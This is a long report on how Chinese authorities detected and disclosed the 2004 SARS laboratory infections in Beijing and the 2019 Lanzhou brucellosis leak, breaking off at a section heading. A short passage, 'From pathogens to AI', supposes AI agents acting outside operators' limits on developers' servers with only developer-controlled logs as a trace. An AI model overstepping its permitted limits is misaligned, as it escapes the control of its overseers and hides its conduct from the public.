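# How China disclosed the 2004 SARS laboratory infections and the 2019 Lanzhou brucellosis leak, and what this predicts for failures in its AI labs

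## What counts as a leak and what counts as disclosing it

In early 2004 the virus that causes severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) escaped from the National Institute of Virology in Beijing. It infected eleven people and killed one, according to Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Chinese authorities notified the World Health Organization (WHO) a day after they recognised the outbreak. In the summer of 2019 a vaccine plant in the north-western city of Lanzhou released *Brucella* bacteria in its waste gas. The bacteria cause brucellosis, a disease people usually catch from livestock that can bring fevers and joint pain for months or years. The public heard nothing for about four months. In December 2019 officials said that 203 people had tested positive. They did not acknowledge that thousands had been infected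 until September 2020, a day after the Chinese news outlet Caixin published an investigation, according to its article *Northwest China’s Lanzhou Finally Recognizes Extent of Last Year’s Brucellosis Outbreak* (2020). The eventual figure was 10,528.

How quickly China disclosed each leak depends on which events mark the start and end of the delay, so calling Beijing fast and Lanzhou slow is too simple. In the Beijing case, the health ministry reported nine infections between 22 and 29 April 2004, according to *SARS Update* (2004) from the CDC, the US disease control agency. The other two infections dated from February, but officials established them only in May, through antibody tests.

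### Leaks, infections and containment

A leak is an unintended release of a pathogen from a laboratory or factory, whether through an infected worker, waste or air. A laboratory-acquired infection is one that somebody catches through laboratory work, and it may cause no symptoms, as *A Review of Accidental Aerosol Generation in Laboratories and Laboratory-associated Infections* notes. Such an infection becomes a leak when the infected person carries the pathogen out of the laboratory, for example by taking the train home, but a leak through a chimney or drain may not infect any staff.

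Nobody knows how often either happens. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, cite a survey that found 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, about 69% of them tied to procedural errors by staff. They think the true number is higher, because laboratories have no general duty to report incidents and face no penalty for not reporting them. Dhawan and colleagues list 70 leaks since 1901, 56 of which caused cases in the surrounding community. Any such list includes only leaks that somebody eventually disclosed, so it leaves out the worst performers on disclosure.

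Laboratories sort their work into four biosafety levels. According to ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a US government guide, Level 1 is for microbes not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults and requires no special equipment. Level 2 covers agents of moderate risk and adds self-closing, lockable doors and equipment for decontaminating waste. Level 3 is for agents that can spread through the air and kill people who inhale them. Staff do every experiment inside a ventilated cabinet or sealed enclosure, and the building draws air from the corridors into the laboratory. Level 4 is for life-threatening agents that have no vaccine or therapy, and staff wear air-supplied suits or use fully enclosed cabinets.

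Garbuglia and colleagues stress that a pathogen's official risk group does not by itself determine the right biosafety level, which depends on what staff will do with the pathogen. WHO recommended level 3 for live SARS virus, but researchers may properly take dead virus to an ordinary room and examine it under a microscope.

The weak point in both cases was therefore inactivation, which means treating a virus or bacterium so that it can no longer infect. Investigators in Beijing suspected that the infections came from a student's badly inactivated SARS sample, and the Lanzhou plant used expired disinfectant. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) lists shelf life among the factors that determine whether a disinfectant works, along with its concentration and contact time with the microbe. *SARS Coronaviruses and Highly Pathogenic Influenza Viruses* (Taylor, Wentworth and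 colleagues, 2005) reports that specialists who met at a workshop in New York State after the Beijing outbreak agreed that laboratories should thoroughly validate their inactivation methods. They also noted that the published data for SARS were incomplete. Failed inactivation is also harder to notice than a dropped flask, because staff who believe a sample is dead have nothing to report until someone falls ill.

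Victims are also hard to count because a seropositive person, who has antibodies showing past or present infection, does not necessarily have the disease. *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a quick screening test followed by a second test, in which the laboratory dilutes the patient's blood serum step by step and checks whether it still makes the bacteria clump. A reaction at a dilution of 1:100 confirms the disease. A weaker reaction, at 1:50, is enough if the patient has symptoms and has been ill for more than a year. Growing the bacterium from a sample is enough on its own to confirm the disease.

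Many people infected with brucellosis never feel ill. *Follow-up outcomes of asymptomatic brucellosis* reports that in screenings of high-risk groups, 16.3% to 92.0% of those infected had no symptoms. So in September 2020 the Lanzhou authorities could give two figures for the same day, 4,646 people with antibodies and 3,245 with confirmed infections, and both could be right. Dhawan and colleagues describe the final 10,528 as "cases", while Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at China's disease control agency, describe them as antibody-positive residents. The second description is safer. An authority can keep its case count low without falsifying anything, by testing few people or by diagnosing few of those who test positive.

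### Seven dates

Public health agencies already time outbreaks in steps. The widely used 7-1-7 target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the responsible authority and seven more to complete the first response. The non-profit Resolve to Save Lives has supported its use in nearly 90 countries, according to Global Health NOW (2026). The target sets no separate deadline for telling the public. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Milestone Dates Reference Guide* (2024) includes that step among the seven early response actions, and the scheme does not track when a final count appears. The dates of public disclosure and of the final count are among the most revealing for a leak, so this report needs a longer list of dates.

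| Step | What the date marks | What tends to hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The pathogen leaves containment | Often nobody notices, and investigators work out the date afterwards |
| First illness | The first infected person has symptoms | Incubation, or an infection without symptoms |
| First detection | Somebody records a suspicion | Vague symptoms and doctors who do not think of the disease |
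| Notification upward | A health authority or regulator hears of it | Fear of blame, or doubt about whose job it is |
| Notification to the WHO | The national government tells the agency | Laboratory confirmation and political consent |
| First public statement | An official body tells the public | Permission from above |
| Full count | The authorities publish the final number of people infected | The amount of testing, and the willingness to diagnose |

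Under the Alliance's definition, a suspected case in a clinic's logbook counts as detection, even without a laboratory result. The start date of an outbreak is often unknown at detection and can move back as investigators find earlier patients, as happened in Beijing. Notifying a health authority is a separate act from notifying the WHO, which usually hears only after local or national officials know.

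Something different controls each step, so a case can pass quickly through one and stall at the next. The first interval depends on biology. SARS patients in Beijing in 2003 fell ill a median of six days after their last known contact with another patient (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2004, *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome, Beijing, 2003*). The next step depends on doctors recognizing the disease. Liu and colleagues reviewed eleven brucellosis infections among laboratory staff and cleaners at Chinese hospitals. Doctors initially suspected brucellosis in only one, though the patients' work ought to have been a clue, and seven were first diagnosed as fever of unknown origin. Rules and careers affect a case only after it has been detected.

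An outbreak can take weeks to detect and still be reported promptly. According to dates from IANPHI (2023), the association of national public health institutes, Uganda's 2022 outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, went undetected for 43 days, but the authority heard of it the day it was detected. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* reports that the median time to detect an outbreak in the region fell between 2017 and 2019, while the median time to notify rose. A long silence before detection therefore doesn't prove concealment, but silence after detection needs explaining.

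A newspaper's discovery of a leak is not a government's disclosure of it, so the two dates should be recorded separately. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, a study of 398 outbreaks from 1996 to 2009, uses the first public report, official or not, which is sensible for measuring when the world found out. Telling the WHO is not public disclosure either, although it can quickly lead to it because the agency publishes outbreak bulletins. WHO reports supplied 33% of the first public communications in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*. In Beijing, these steps came close together. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) dates the first report of the outbreak to 22 April, and by the next day China's state news agency, Xinhua, had linked a patient to the laboratory, according to CIDRAP News' *New SARS cases in China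 may stem from lab* (2004).

The disclosure delay is the number of days between a starting point, which must be stated because the result depends on it, and the first public statement. For Lanzhou, suppose the first public statement was the official briefing of 26 December 2019, where residents near the plant learned that they might have been exposed (AsiaNews, 2020). The delay is 155 days from the first day of the release, 24 July, but 28 days from the first positive tests that Liu and colleagues record, on 28 November. The longer delay measures how long people went unwarned, and the shorter one is closer to a measure of official candour. The full count of infections took another eleven months, after interim counts of 3,245 and 6,620. *Brucellosis outbreak in China* (Fuchs, 2020) quotes the second interim count from a party newspaper.

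### Who tells whom in China

The health ministry, now the National Health Commission, is the central actor on paper, but in practice it was weak. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang, in a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), points out that the minister had no seat in the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, and that provincial and city governments controlled the staff and budgets of their health bureaus. A ministry directive was mostly guidance, and whether anyone followed it depended on the local government's consent.

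The Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) is the technical agency. Hospitals and local disease-control centres send it reports and samples, although in 2003 it had to bargain with local centres even for SARS samples. In 2004 it was also the parent body of the Beijing virology institute where the SARS leak occurred, so it was in charge of tracking an outbreak that came from its own laboratory.

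Provincial and city governments make most of the public statements. In the Lanzhou case, Gansu province and the city held the December briefing together, and the city's health commission published the later tallies. These governments answer to the party and to the next level of government above them, and local economic growth has long been one measure of their performance.

State-owned companies add a financial motive. Shares in China Animal Husbandry Industry, the listed state company that owned the Lanzhou plant, fell nearly 10% on the day the city published its September 2020 figure, Caixin reported. Chinese regulation also divides supervision between health authorities, which oversee laboratories concerned with human health, and veterinary authorities, which oversee those that work on animals, according to an English translation held by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. When a leak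 from an animal laboratory infects people, responsibility therefore passes from the veterinary authorities to the health authorities.

### The concealment of 2003

All these actors had been through a disaster the year before the Beijing leak. SARS appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. On 27 January 2003 investigators sent the provincial health bureau a report marked "top secret". By Huang's account, nobody read it for three days because no official authorised to open it was available. Secrecy rules classed any infectious outbreak as a state secret until the health ministry, or a body it authorised, announced it, so a doctor or journalist who spoke out risked prosecution. Guangdong admitted to 305 cases on 11 February, after rumours had spread by text message, but its propaganda bureau halted reporting again on 23 February. In Beijing the city government hid the scale of the epidemic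 from both residents and the party leadership, and military hospitals withheld their figures from the ministry. On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, gave the capital's total as 12 cases. Six days later his deputy said 22, and on the same day a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, said he knew of at least 120 in three hospitals, according to an analysis from Stanford's Hoover Institution. Beijing eventually had 2,521 probable cases. The leadership removed both Zhang and the mayor of Beijing on 20 April, and by one estimate nearly 1,000 officials had faced discipline by the end of May.

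Officials had reasons both to report outbreaks and to hide them. Hiding SARS had ended careers, and a new internet-based system let hospitals report suspected cases straight to China CDC and the ministry. But the government had also begun to hold local officials personally responsible for the number of cases in their areas, and Huang warned that an official who feared for his post might well choose to lie. He also observed that only preventing the return of SARS got top priority, while leaders stayed largely silent about most other infectious diseases. This evidence would lead one to expect quick disclosure if SARS came back in 2004, but gives much less reason to expect it for a livestock disease in Gansu.

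### From pathogens to AI

A frontier AI lab is a company or institute that trains AI models near the limit of current ability. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a browser or a command line. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or acts outside the limits its operators set. The WHO's biosafety manual also uses "incident" broadly, to include near misses, and uses "accident" for actual harm.

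The case for comparing laboratory leaks with AI failures rests on institutions, since a bacterium and an AI model have almost nothing in common technically. In both cases, a specialised organisation holds something that outsiders cannot easily inspect. Its own staff may well be the first to know when something goes wrong, and in China whatever they report goes to officials who answer to their superiors before they answer to the public. The laboratory leaks are also old enough that investigators have established most of the seven dates. The comparison is weakest at detection. A leaked pathogen makes people ill, and sooner or later they go to hospitals that the laboratory does not run. When an AI agent oversteps its limits on its developer's own servers, the only trace may be a log file that the developer controls.

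## The SARS infections at the Beijing virology institute in 2004

The People's Hospital of Peking University, which had no connection to the National Institute of Virology, raised the alarm in Beijing on 21 April 2004. It told its district disease-control centre that a 20-year-old nurse with severe pneumonia had antibodies to the SARS virus. By then, people from one of the institute's laboratories had been falling ill for more than ten weeks. One of them, a student, had infected the nurse and twice taken a long-distance train with a fever.

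The most detailed account comes from Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*. Liang was deputy head of Beijing's health bureau, and the journal's copyright belongs to China CDC, the institute's parent body, so these are officials describing an outbreak they had managed. They write frankly about the laboratory but judge the response generously. WHO's bulletins from the time provide a check on their account. Chinese magazines added details from insiders, many of which Demaneuf (2020) collected in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. He belongs to DRASTIC, a group that investigates the origins of the covid-19 virus, and he accuses the Chinese authorities of obstructing the truth, so his paper is more useful for its dates than for its judgments.

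### Warnings before the outbreak

After the 2003 epidemic, the health ministry made the institute one of six national stores for SARS samples. Its Diarrhoea Virus Laboratory, whose staff specialised in gut viruses, began studying SARS as well. Only 20 or 30 of the institute's more than 200 researchers held certificates for level 3 work, according to Demaneuf's summary of reporting by the business magazine Caijing. Space was so short that staff moved a refrigerator containing SARS samples into a corridor. They padlocked it and put a seal on the door.

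Researchers in Singapore and Taiwan had caught SARS in their laboratories in the second half of 2003, and on 18 December WHO warned that laboratories now posed the greatest threat of a new outbreak. The Chinese ministry ordered tighter control of SARS samples the same day and soon began inspections. One of its officials, Qi Guoming, told a state television reporter that causing an infection through an accident would be "a crime against the people and society". He presumably meant to make laboratories careful, but such a threat also gives a department head a reason not to suspect SARS when a colleague has a fever.

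In February 2004 health ministry leaders visited the institute and found problems. They asked China CDC for a plan to correct them, but it did not seriously carry out the plan, according to another Chinese magazine, Xinmin Weekly. Demaneuf wonders whether the first illnesses at the laboratory prompted the visit, but he offers no evidence, and the ministry was inspecting such laboratories that winter anyway.

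### Eleven infections

Two workers who had been experimenting on the SARS virus fell ill in early February. Demaneuf, drawing on Caijing, dates their high fever and diarrhoea to 8 February. They sought treatment at Beijing hospitals and recovered. Investigators found no one they had infected.

A 26-year-old postgraduate from Anhui Medical University, whom the Chinese press called Song, joined the same laboratory on 7 March. She was studying respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of chest infections in children, and said she had never been in a laboratory that stored the SARS virus. She left on 22 March, went home to Anhui province and developed a fever on 25 March. She returned to Beijing by train and entered Jiangong Hospital on 29 March with pneumonia. Her mother, a 53-year-old physician, came to look after her two days later. On 2 April they took the train back to Anhui, where two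 more hospitals treated Song.

Li, the nurse who had cared for Song at Jiangong Hospital, fell ill on 5 April. Her doctors first treated her for an ordinary lung infection. On 8 April a panel of specialists strongly suspected tuberculosis and recommended adding drugs for it. On 14 April another panel diagnosed severe pneumonia and sent her to the People's Hospital. Doctors there found no history of contact with a SARS patient, because nobody yet knew that Song had SARS, but they still isolated Li in intensive care. Over the next three days her aunt and mother, who had been nursing her, developed fevers. By 19 April her chest X-ray looked like SARS, and two days later her antibody test was positive.

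Health officials in Anhui were reaching the same conclusion. Song's mother had fallen ill on 8 April and died on 19 April, and the local health department then activated its SARS warning procedure. Song's blood tested positive on 21 April, the same day as the nurse's, according to the Xinhua account that CIDRAP News relayed.

Meanwhile a 31-year-old researcher from Song's laboratory had developed a fever on 17 April. Song probably did not infect him. Liang and colleagues found no close contact between the two. According to Demaneuf, they had last met briefly in a corridor about 15 days before his symptoms began, which is longer than WHO's maximum incubation period of ten days. Walgate reported in *SARS escaped Beijing lab twice* that a WHO spokesman said on 26 April that the two had apparently caught the virus in separate incidents.

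| Person | Probable source | First symptoms | Diagnosis or positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratory workers | Laboratory | Early February | Antibody tests in May |
| Song, student | Laboratory | 25 March | 21 or 23 April |
| Li, nurse | Song | 5 April | 22 April |
| Song's mother | Song | 8 April | 23 April, after her death |
| Nurse's aunt | Nurse | 16 April | 25 April |
| Second researcher | Laboratory | 17 April | 22 or 23 April |
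| Nurse's mother | Nurse | 17 April | 25 April |
| Retired doctor's daughter-in-law | Nurse | 18 April | 25 April |
| Nurse's father | Nurse | 19 April | 25 April |
| Retired doctor in the nurse's ward | Nurse | 19 April | 26 April |

Most of these dates come from Liang and colleagues, who date Song's diagnosis to 21 April in one passage and 23 April in another. The difference probably arose because Xinhua reported positive blood tests on both days, the first raising suspicion and the second confirming the diagnosis. Liang and colleagues also describe the daughter-in-law as a patient, whereas Demaneuf says she accompanied the retired doctor to hospital.

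Until 1 April, authorities throughout China reported SARS cases daily. Daily reporting ended while Song was in a Beijing hospital with undiagnosed SARS. This does not explain the late detection, because both February workers and Song had gone to hospital while the reports were still required. No doctor had thought of SARS, so no report named them. When the ministry later revived daily reporting, local authorities had to report even on days without a case, according to CIDRAP's *China cancels SARS emergency measures*. Such a report shows that officials are still paying attention, but it can't include a patient whose doctors are treating her for tuberculosis. At most, the end of daily reporting removed a reminder for the doctors who saw the nurse and Song's mother in April.

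Asking Song about her job might have helped more, because she had pneumonia and worked at an institute that held live SARS virus. Liang and colleagues fault hospital staff for not taking a detailed occupational history, and her laboratory for showing too little concern about her illness. Caijing reported that the institute did not suspect SARS and made no further enquiries after her mother took her to Anhui.

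### Alarm and quarantine

The authorities moved quickly once they had the nurse's result. On 22 April the ministry told WHO of one suspected case, and Beijing opened a SARS headquarters. On 23 April the ministry raised the number of possible cases to four, according to CDC's *Four Possible SARS Cases Reported in China* (2004), and the authorities closed the institute. The ministry also said publicly that experts had tentatively traced the outbreak to infected laboratory workers, according to Radio Free Asia's *CHINA ANNOUNCES ONE DEATH FROM SARS, THREE OTHER CASES* (2004). This admission was awkward because the laboratory belonged to China CDC, and the ministry could have announced the patients without saying where two of them worked. Four more cases followed on 25 April and the ninth on 28 April.

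Doctors had treated or assessed the patients in open wards at seven hospitals, five in Beijing and two in Anhui, before anyone suspected SARS. WHO also worried about the train journeys. On 23 April the authorities had 188 of the nurse's contacts under observation in Beijing and 117 people in quarantine in Anhui. Five days later the Beijing figure was nearly 700. When the authorities stopped adding people in early May, they had quarantined 747 in Beijing and 115 in Anhui for 14 days each, almost a hundred people for each of the nine patients then known.

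Dhawan and colleagues place all 747 people at the virology institute, but Liang and colleagues' figure also includes people exposed in hospitals. Caijing reported that more than 260 of the institute's staff, students and family members had to leave or go into quarantine, and that a resort in a town outside the city took in 145 people. A few staff stayed inside the closed building to continue essential experiments and look after the laboratory animals.

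The ministry had asked WHO for help, and the first members of a WHO team were in Beijing by 28 April. Shigeru Omi, WHO's director for the Western Pacific, had already criticised the laboratory's safeguards at a news conference in Manila. On 30 April and again on 4 May, a joint team of WHO and Chinese investigators entered the institute in full protective equipment. The Chinese investigators took the samples, and WHO's SARS laboratory in Hong Kong also analysed some of them. After the second visit, WHO reported that no single source or mistake seemed likely to explain both researchers' infections.

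On 18 May, WHO declared the chain of transmission broken in *China's latest SARS outbreak has been contained, but biosafety concerns remain* (2004). More than three weeks had passed since the last patient went into isolation, over twice the longest incubation period. CIDRAP's *WHO says SARS outbreak is contained, but cause still unclear* (2004) reported that WHO had "serious concerns" about how and where the institute had used and stored the virus, and thought that an exact explanation might never emerge. On 20 May, *Breaches of safety regulations are probable cause of recent SARS outbreak* (Parry, 2004) reported WHO's view that staff had broken safety procedures on at least two occasions.

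Omi later praised the Chinese authorities for acting swiftly "once the alarm had been raised". Contact tracing took hours, but Song had been ill for about four weeks before anyone diagnosed SARS, and by then every infection in the outbreak had already happened. All nine patients had symptoms by 19 April. The quarantine prevented a fourth generation of patients.

### How live virus reached an ordinary bench

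Before taking SARS virus out of the level 3 laboratory, staff at the institute tried to kill it by mixing it with two detergents, 0.5% NP-40 and 1% sodium dodecyl sulfate, and leaving it in an ice bath for 30 minutes. The idea was reasonable because the virus has a fatty outer coat and detergents break up fats.

Only an experiment could show whether this mixture killed all the virus in half an hour at that temperature. The usual test is to add some of the treated material to living cells and see whether virus grows in them. Liang and colleagues report that nobody had evaluated the method and that staff did not check individual batches. Even a treatment that destroys 99.99% of the virus can be dangerous, because it leaves a thousand infectious particles in a tube that held ten million.

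According to Demaneuf's summary of the ministry's findings, staff had adopted the method without review by the institute's academic committee, and the department's director had approved it without the authority to do so. The ministry also criticised the department for assigning risky research to graduate students and fellows who lacked the knowledge for it.

After the Spring Festival in late January, a worker surnamed Ren several times took treated virus out of the level 3 laboratory and experimented on it in an ordinary one, according to a *People's Daily* article of 1 July 2004 excerpted by Chinascope, a website that follows Chinese media. Ren had no reason to think the treated virus was still alive. The newspaper Southern Weekend reported that the ordinary laboratory had an electron microscope, which Ren needed to examine the virus particles.

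Other people in the room had even less reason to worry. Song, for example, was working on a different virus. She would have had reason to wear protection against SARS only if she had known that somebody nearby was handling it and that the method for killing it was untested.

### The case against the institute

The ministry appointed a panel of seven experts, drawn from the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, Beijing's disease-control centre and China CDC itself. WHO experts supported its work. The panel concluded that the institute was the most likely source, and Liang and colleagues set out four lines of evidence:

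1. At least four people infected in the first months of 2004 worked at the institute.
2. All four belonged to one unit, the Diarrhoea Virus Laboratory.
3. Fluid from around the lungs of Song's mother contained a fragment of SARS genetic material that closely matched a strain used in the ordinary laboratory.
4. Infection from a patient outside the laboratory, or from a wild animal, was almost impossible.

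The first two points amount to one strong point, that four members of a single laboratory caught a disease that had almost vanished from the world. The genetic match is the only physical link between a patient and the institute's stock, and it is valuable because Song's mother had never worked there. It would be stronger evidence if it covered the whole genome. As for other possible sources, the last known SARS patients in China had fallen ill in Guangdong in December and January. Their illness was mild, and WHO knew of nobody who had caught it from them.

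How the virus got out is less certain. Neither Song nor the second researcher entered the level 3 laboratory in 2004, so investigators looked at the ordinary laboratory instead. Staff had used treated virus there several times early in the year, on dates that fitted the likely incubation periods of all four infected workers. One of the February patients had also entered the level 3 laboratory and might have caught the virus there, but investigators found no sign that she had passed it to Song or the other researcher. The infections ran from early February to mid-April, which suggests that staff were exposed to live virus repeatedly, since a single spill in February was unlikely to infect someone two months later.

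In a statement in early July, WHO's regional office accepted that the most likely cause was virus whose inactivation had not been tested. The statement is reprinted in full in Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons for Global Public Health* (2004). The office cautioned that WHO had not received all the detailed information, that investigators had not yet thoroughly assessed all the institute's practices, and that other explanations remained possible. More than two months after the outbreak, WHO still had no experiment showing whether the detergent method left virus alive, and the office called for further work to verify the method.

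Liang and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the laboratory studied live SARS virus. They write in one place that it did, and a few lines later that no such studies were known to have taken place there. WHO's statement supports the second version. If the first were right, a simpler explanation would be that somebody handled live virus where they should not have.

### Resignations and removals

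The ministry published its findings on 1 July and classed the outbreak as a major incident caused by negligence, according to Radio Free Asia's *TOP CHINESE DISEASE EXPERT QUITS OVER SARS OUTBREAK* (2004). Wu Yi, the vice-premier and health minister, announced the penalties that day at a meeting of China CDC staff.

Five officials lost their posts. Early reports were unclear about who had resigned. China Daily's *CDC director resigns for SARS outbreak* (2004) says the director left along with "several others". Zhang's *Officials punished for SARS virus leak* (2004), published the next day, reports that the ministry accepted the resignations of Li Liming, China CDC's director, and his deputy, and removed Ruan Li, who ran the virology institute, and two other officials. Demaneuf identifies those two as Ruan's deputy and the head of the diarrhoea virus department. All five also received other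 disciplinary punishments. The ministry did not punish Ren, the student who had carried the samples.

Li had already accepted blame in May at a meeting of the institute. He said that the infections in Singapore and Taiwan had stopped with the first patient, while those from his own agency had spread to a third generation of cases. He apologised to the government and the people.

Demaneuf regards the penalties as largely symbolic. Ruan remained a professor at the institute, his former deputy had regained his title by 2012, and at least four of the five officials went on working in medicine or virology. An eminent virologist who had encouraged the department's head to study SARS was not punished. But losing the top job at the national disease-control agency is more than symbolic, and other directors would have noticed both that penalty and the charges. Besides the untested method and the use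 of ordinary laboratories, Zhang lists a failure to report promptly that researchers were unwell.

### The two February infections

The government announced the April patients within days, but the public did not learn about the two workers who had fallen ill in February until May, when a magazine reported their cases.

Some people at the laboratory probably knew in February that colleagues were ill. The ministry found that the laboratory had failed to report several fevers among its staff. According to Demaneuf's summary of the findings, two workers had developed fevers and one had spent two weeks in hospital, but nobody had paid attention or reported it. He does not name the workers there, so they may or may not be the two who were ill in February.

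Both workers went to hospital in February, but that doesn't show that the institute knew they had SARS. Li, the nurse, spent about two weeks under medical care with SARS before anyone tested her for it. Dhawan and colleagues argue from the hospital visits that the infections "were known" before the antibody tests, and they suggest that the institute may have withheld this information. Demaneuf, who suspects an internal cover-up, concedes that it is unclear whether the institute knew before May.

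Even if managers never considered SARS, that does not excuse much, because these two people worked with the virus and became feverish at about the same time, less than two months after WHO warned about laboratory infections. A blood test in February or March could have shown whether they had SARS. Had the institute ordered one, it would have had grounds to stop using the treated virus before Song arrived on 7 March. No outside authority received a warning, whether managers suspected SARS and kept quiet or never considered it.

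Investigators found the infections in May, when the ministry arranged antibody tests for the institute's staff. A positive test does not show exactly when someone was infected, so the February date is based on when the two workers were ill. This may be why WHO wrote only that they "appear to have suffered from SARS-like illnesses" that month.

Caijing reported the two extra infections online on 21 May, three days after WHO declared the outbreak over with a total of nine cases. Official confirmation came on 1 July, when the ministry's findings mentioned that the two workers had tested positive. According to Demaneuf, the findings left both workers out of the case count and did not say that the illnesses dated from February, although WHO's statement did.

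That statement shows that WHO acknowledged the February infections about three months earlier than Dhawan and colleagues suggest. They write that the joint review by WHO and China omitted the infections, and that WHO recognised them only in a report of October 2004. Demaneuf likewise claims that WHO did not mention them at the time. The October report does describe them, as two additional cases found in a survey of contacts at the laboratory. But the July statement, reprinted by Infection Control Today, had already reported two more infected workers, who fell ill in early February and tested positive for antibodies. Liang and colleagues cite the same statement, with 2 July in its web address.

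The ministry's silence is easier to establish than the institute's. It had organised the tests, and a journalist had the results by 21 May at the latest, but the ministry confirmed them only at the start of July. It may have wanted to finish its investigation first. In April, however, it had announced patients and a suspected laboratory source while the results were still provisional. The April cases were more urgent because the patients could infect others, and the authorities needed to find everyone who had shared a ward or a railway carriage with them. The February workers had recovered months before. Telling the public about them would have protected nobody immediately, and would have revealed that staff had been catching SARS at the laboratory since the winter.

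The evidence best fits a total of eleven known infections, nine of them confirmed during the outbreak, but authorities continued to give different counts. Zhang still gave the total as nine on 2 July, the day after the ministry mentioned the extra infections. Liang and colleagues count eleven and say the Hong Kong laboratory confirmed them all. Yet in their discussion they divide the eleven into nine confirmed cases and two people whom investigators later found to have antibodies, and WHO attributed those two results to a Chinese national laboratory.

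## The Lanzhou brucellosis leak, 2019 to 2020

The plant that released *Brucella* in Lanzhou stood among blocks of flats. From about September 2019, some residents had low fevers and painful joints and did not know why. The first clue came in November, when someone at a nearby research institute found the bacteria in laboratory mice.

### Live bacteria in the exhaust

The Lanzhou Biopharmaceutical Plant had approval to make two brucellosis vaccines for livestock. Both contain live bacteria from weakened strains, which give an animal immunity without making it seriously ill. Staff grew the bacteria in fermentation tanks, whose waste gas carried droplets of the culture. Disinfectant should have killed the bacteria before the gas left the building, but between 24 July and 20 August 2019 the plant used expired disinfectant.

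Huanqiu's *甘肃通报兰州兽研所布病事件* (2019), a Chinese news report, reprints in full the 26 December notice in which officials explained this. They wrote that a light south-east wind blew the droplets towards the Lanzhou Veterinary Research Institute, less than 500 metres north of the plant, and that people there breathed them in. They also wrote that the plant had passed nine inspections under the manufacturing rules for animal medicines, that every batch of its brucellosis vaccine since 2016 had been approved, and that the five batches inspectors sampled in 2019 had passed. Batch tests could hardly have caught the leak, because they check the vaccine, which is supposed to contain live bacteria, and not the gas, where the problem was.

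Officials argued that the strains were weak and that the wind had dispersed the droplets, so anyone nearby had received only a low dose. But Liu and colleagues estimate that inhaling just 10 to 100 *Brucella* organisms can infect someone.

Symptoms start five to 60 days after infection, and a recent case needs a combination of antibiotics for six to twelve weeks, according to Fuchs. A chronic case can need six months of treatment. Infectious-disease doctors interviewed for Caixin's *A Year On, a Quieter Outbreak Still Sickens Thousands in Northwest China* (2020) said a cure was very likely within six months of infection. After that, the damage may be permanent even if the drugs kill the bacteria. For people who breathed in the plant's exhaust, the six months ended between 24 January and 20 February 2020. Someone who first heard of the leak on 26 December therefore had four to eight weeks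 to get a test, a diagnosis and a prescription.

A 40-year-old shopkeeper, whom Caixin calls Gao Hong, began having fevers in September, and cold remedies did not help. She tested positive for antibodies on 5 January. Over several months, doctors at different hospitals treated her for osteoarthritis or rheumatoid arthritis, and she was diagnosed with brucellosis only in early March. A doctor told her that by then she had missed the best time for treatment and the disease had become chronic. From July she had trouble walking without help.

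### Mice, students and rumours

Students at the veterinary institute told Caixin that a researcher found the infected mice in mid-November, and that two students on the same project then tested positive. The official account starts on 28 November with the two students' results and leaves out the discovery in the mice. Both students belonged to a team working on foot-and-mouth disease, and by 29 November four members of the team had antibodies. Students across the institute became alarmed, and many went on their own initiative to hospitals or disease-control centres for tests.

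The institute made a statement on Friday 6 December, after the news had begun spreading online. China Daily's *Brucellosis confirmed in 65 people from Lanzhou veterinary institute* (2019) gave the number infected that day and reported that the first four students were in hospital. By Monday the number had reached 96, according to a city health commission official quoted in Sixth Tone's *96 Chinese Veterinary Researchers Infected With Brucellosis*. Laboratory mice seemed the obvious source, but a researcher told Caixin that many of the infected staff had no contact with animals. Investigators later found no evidence that laboratory animals had caused the cluster, so the mice may have been exposed through the same air as the staff.

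On 6 December the city's health commission also announced that it was taking precautions to keep brucellosis from threatening the surrounding neighbourhoods. The bacteria had reached them more than three months earlier.

The plant's brucellosis workshop stopped production the next day, 7 December. Gelonghui's *蘭州廠涉及病原微生物的疫苗生產車間將於今年底前遷出蘭州廠現址* (2020) relays a provincial notice of 14 January, passed on to investors by the company, that lists the closure among the steps the authorities had taken. If that is right, someone in authority already suspected the plant strongly enough to halt part of it. Yet the province's next public advice, on 11 December, was for laboratory workers, whom its health commission urged to learn the safety rules and protect themselves from infection at work, according to China Daily's *Better biosafety oversight planned after outbreak* (2019).

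The investigators may have closed the workshop only as a precaution. The national ministries sent more than 40 experts to Lanzhou, who took until late December to trace the source. Even without a confirmed source, the people in the flats could have been told that the plant was under investigation and that anyone with an unexplained fever should ask for a *Brucella* test. That warning would have given them almost three more weeks of the treatment window.

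On 7 December a hospital in Heilongjiang province, more than 1,300 miles from Lanzhou, diagnosed brucellosis in six veterinary students and entered the cases in the internet-based reporting system that China had built after SARS. The provincial disease-control centre noticed the cases at five that afternoon, according to *Heilongjiang Health Commission notified some students of Brucella antibody* (2019). Thirteen people in the province eventually tested positive. The Gansu officials wrote that all thirteen had worked briefly at the Lanzhou institute in August, whereas South China Morning Post's *200 Chinese academics catch brucella infection from vaccine factory’s pollution, investigators say* describes them as its former students. The cases helped investigators work out when the exposure happened, because a visitor who was in Lanzhou only in August probably caught the infection then.

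The Heilongjiang cases also show that the reporting system can alert a province within hours, but only after a doctor has made a diagnosis, which few doctors in Lanzhou did.

### What the plant knew

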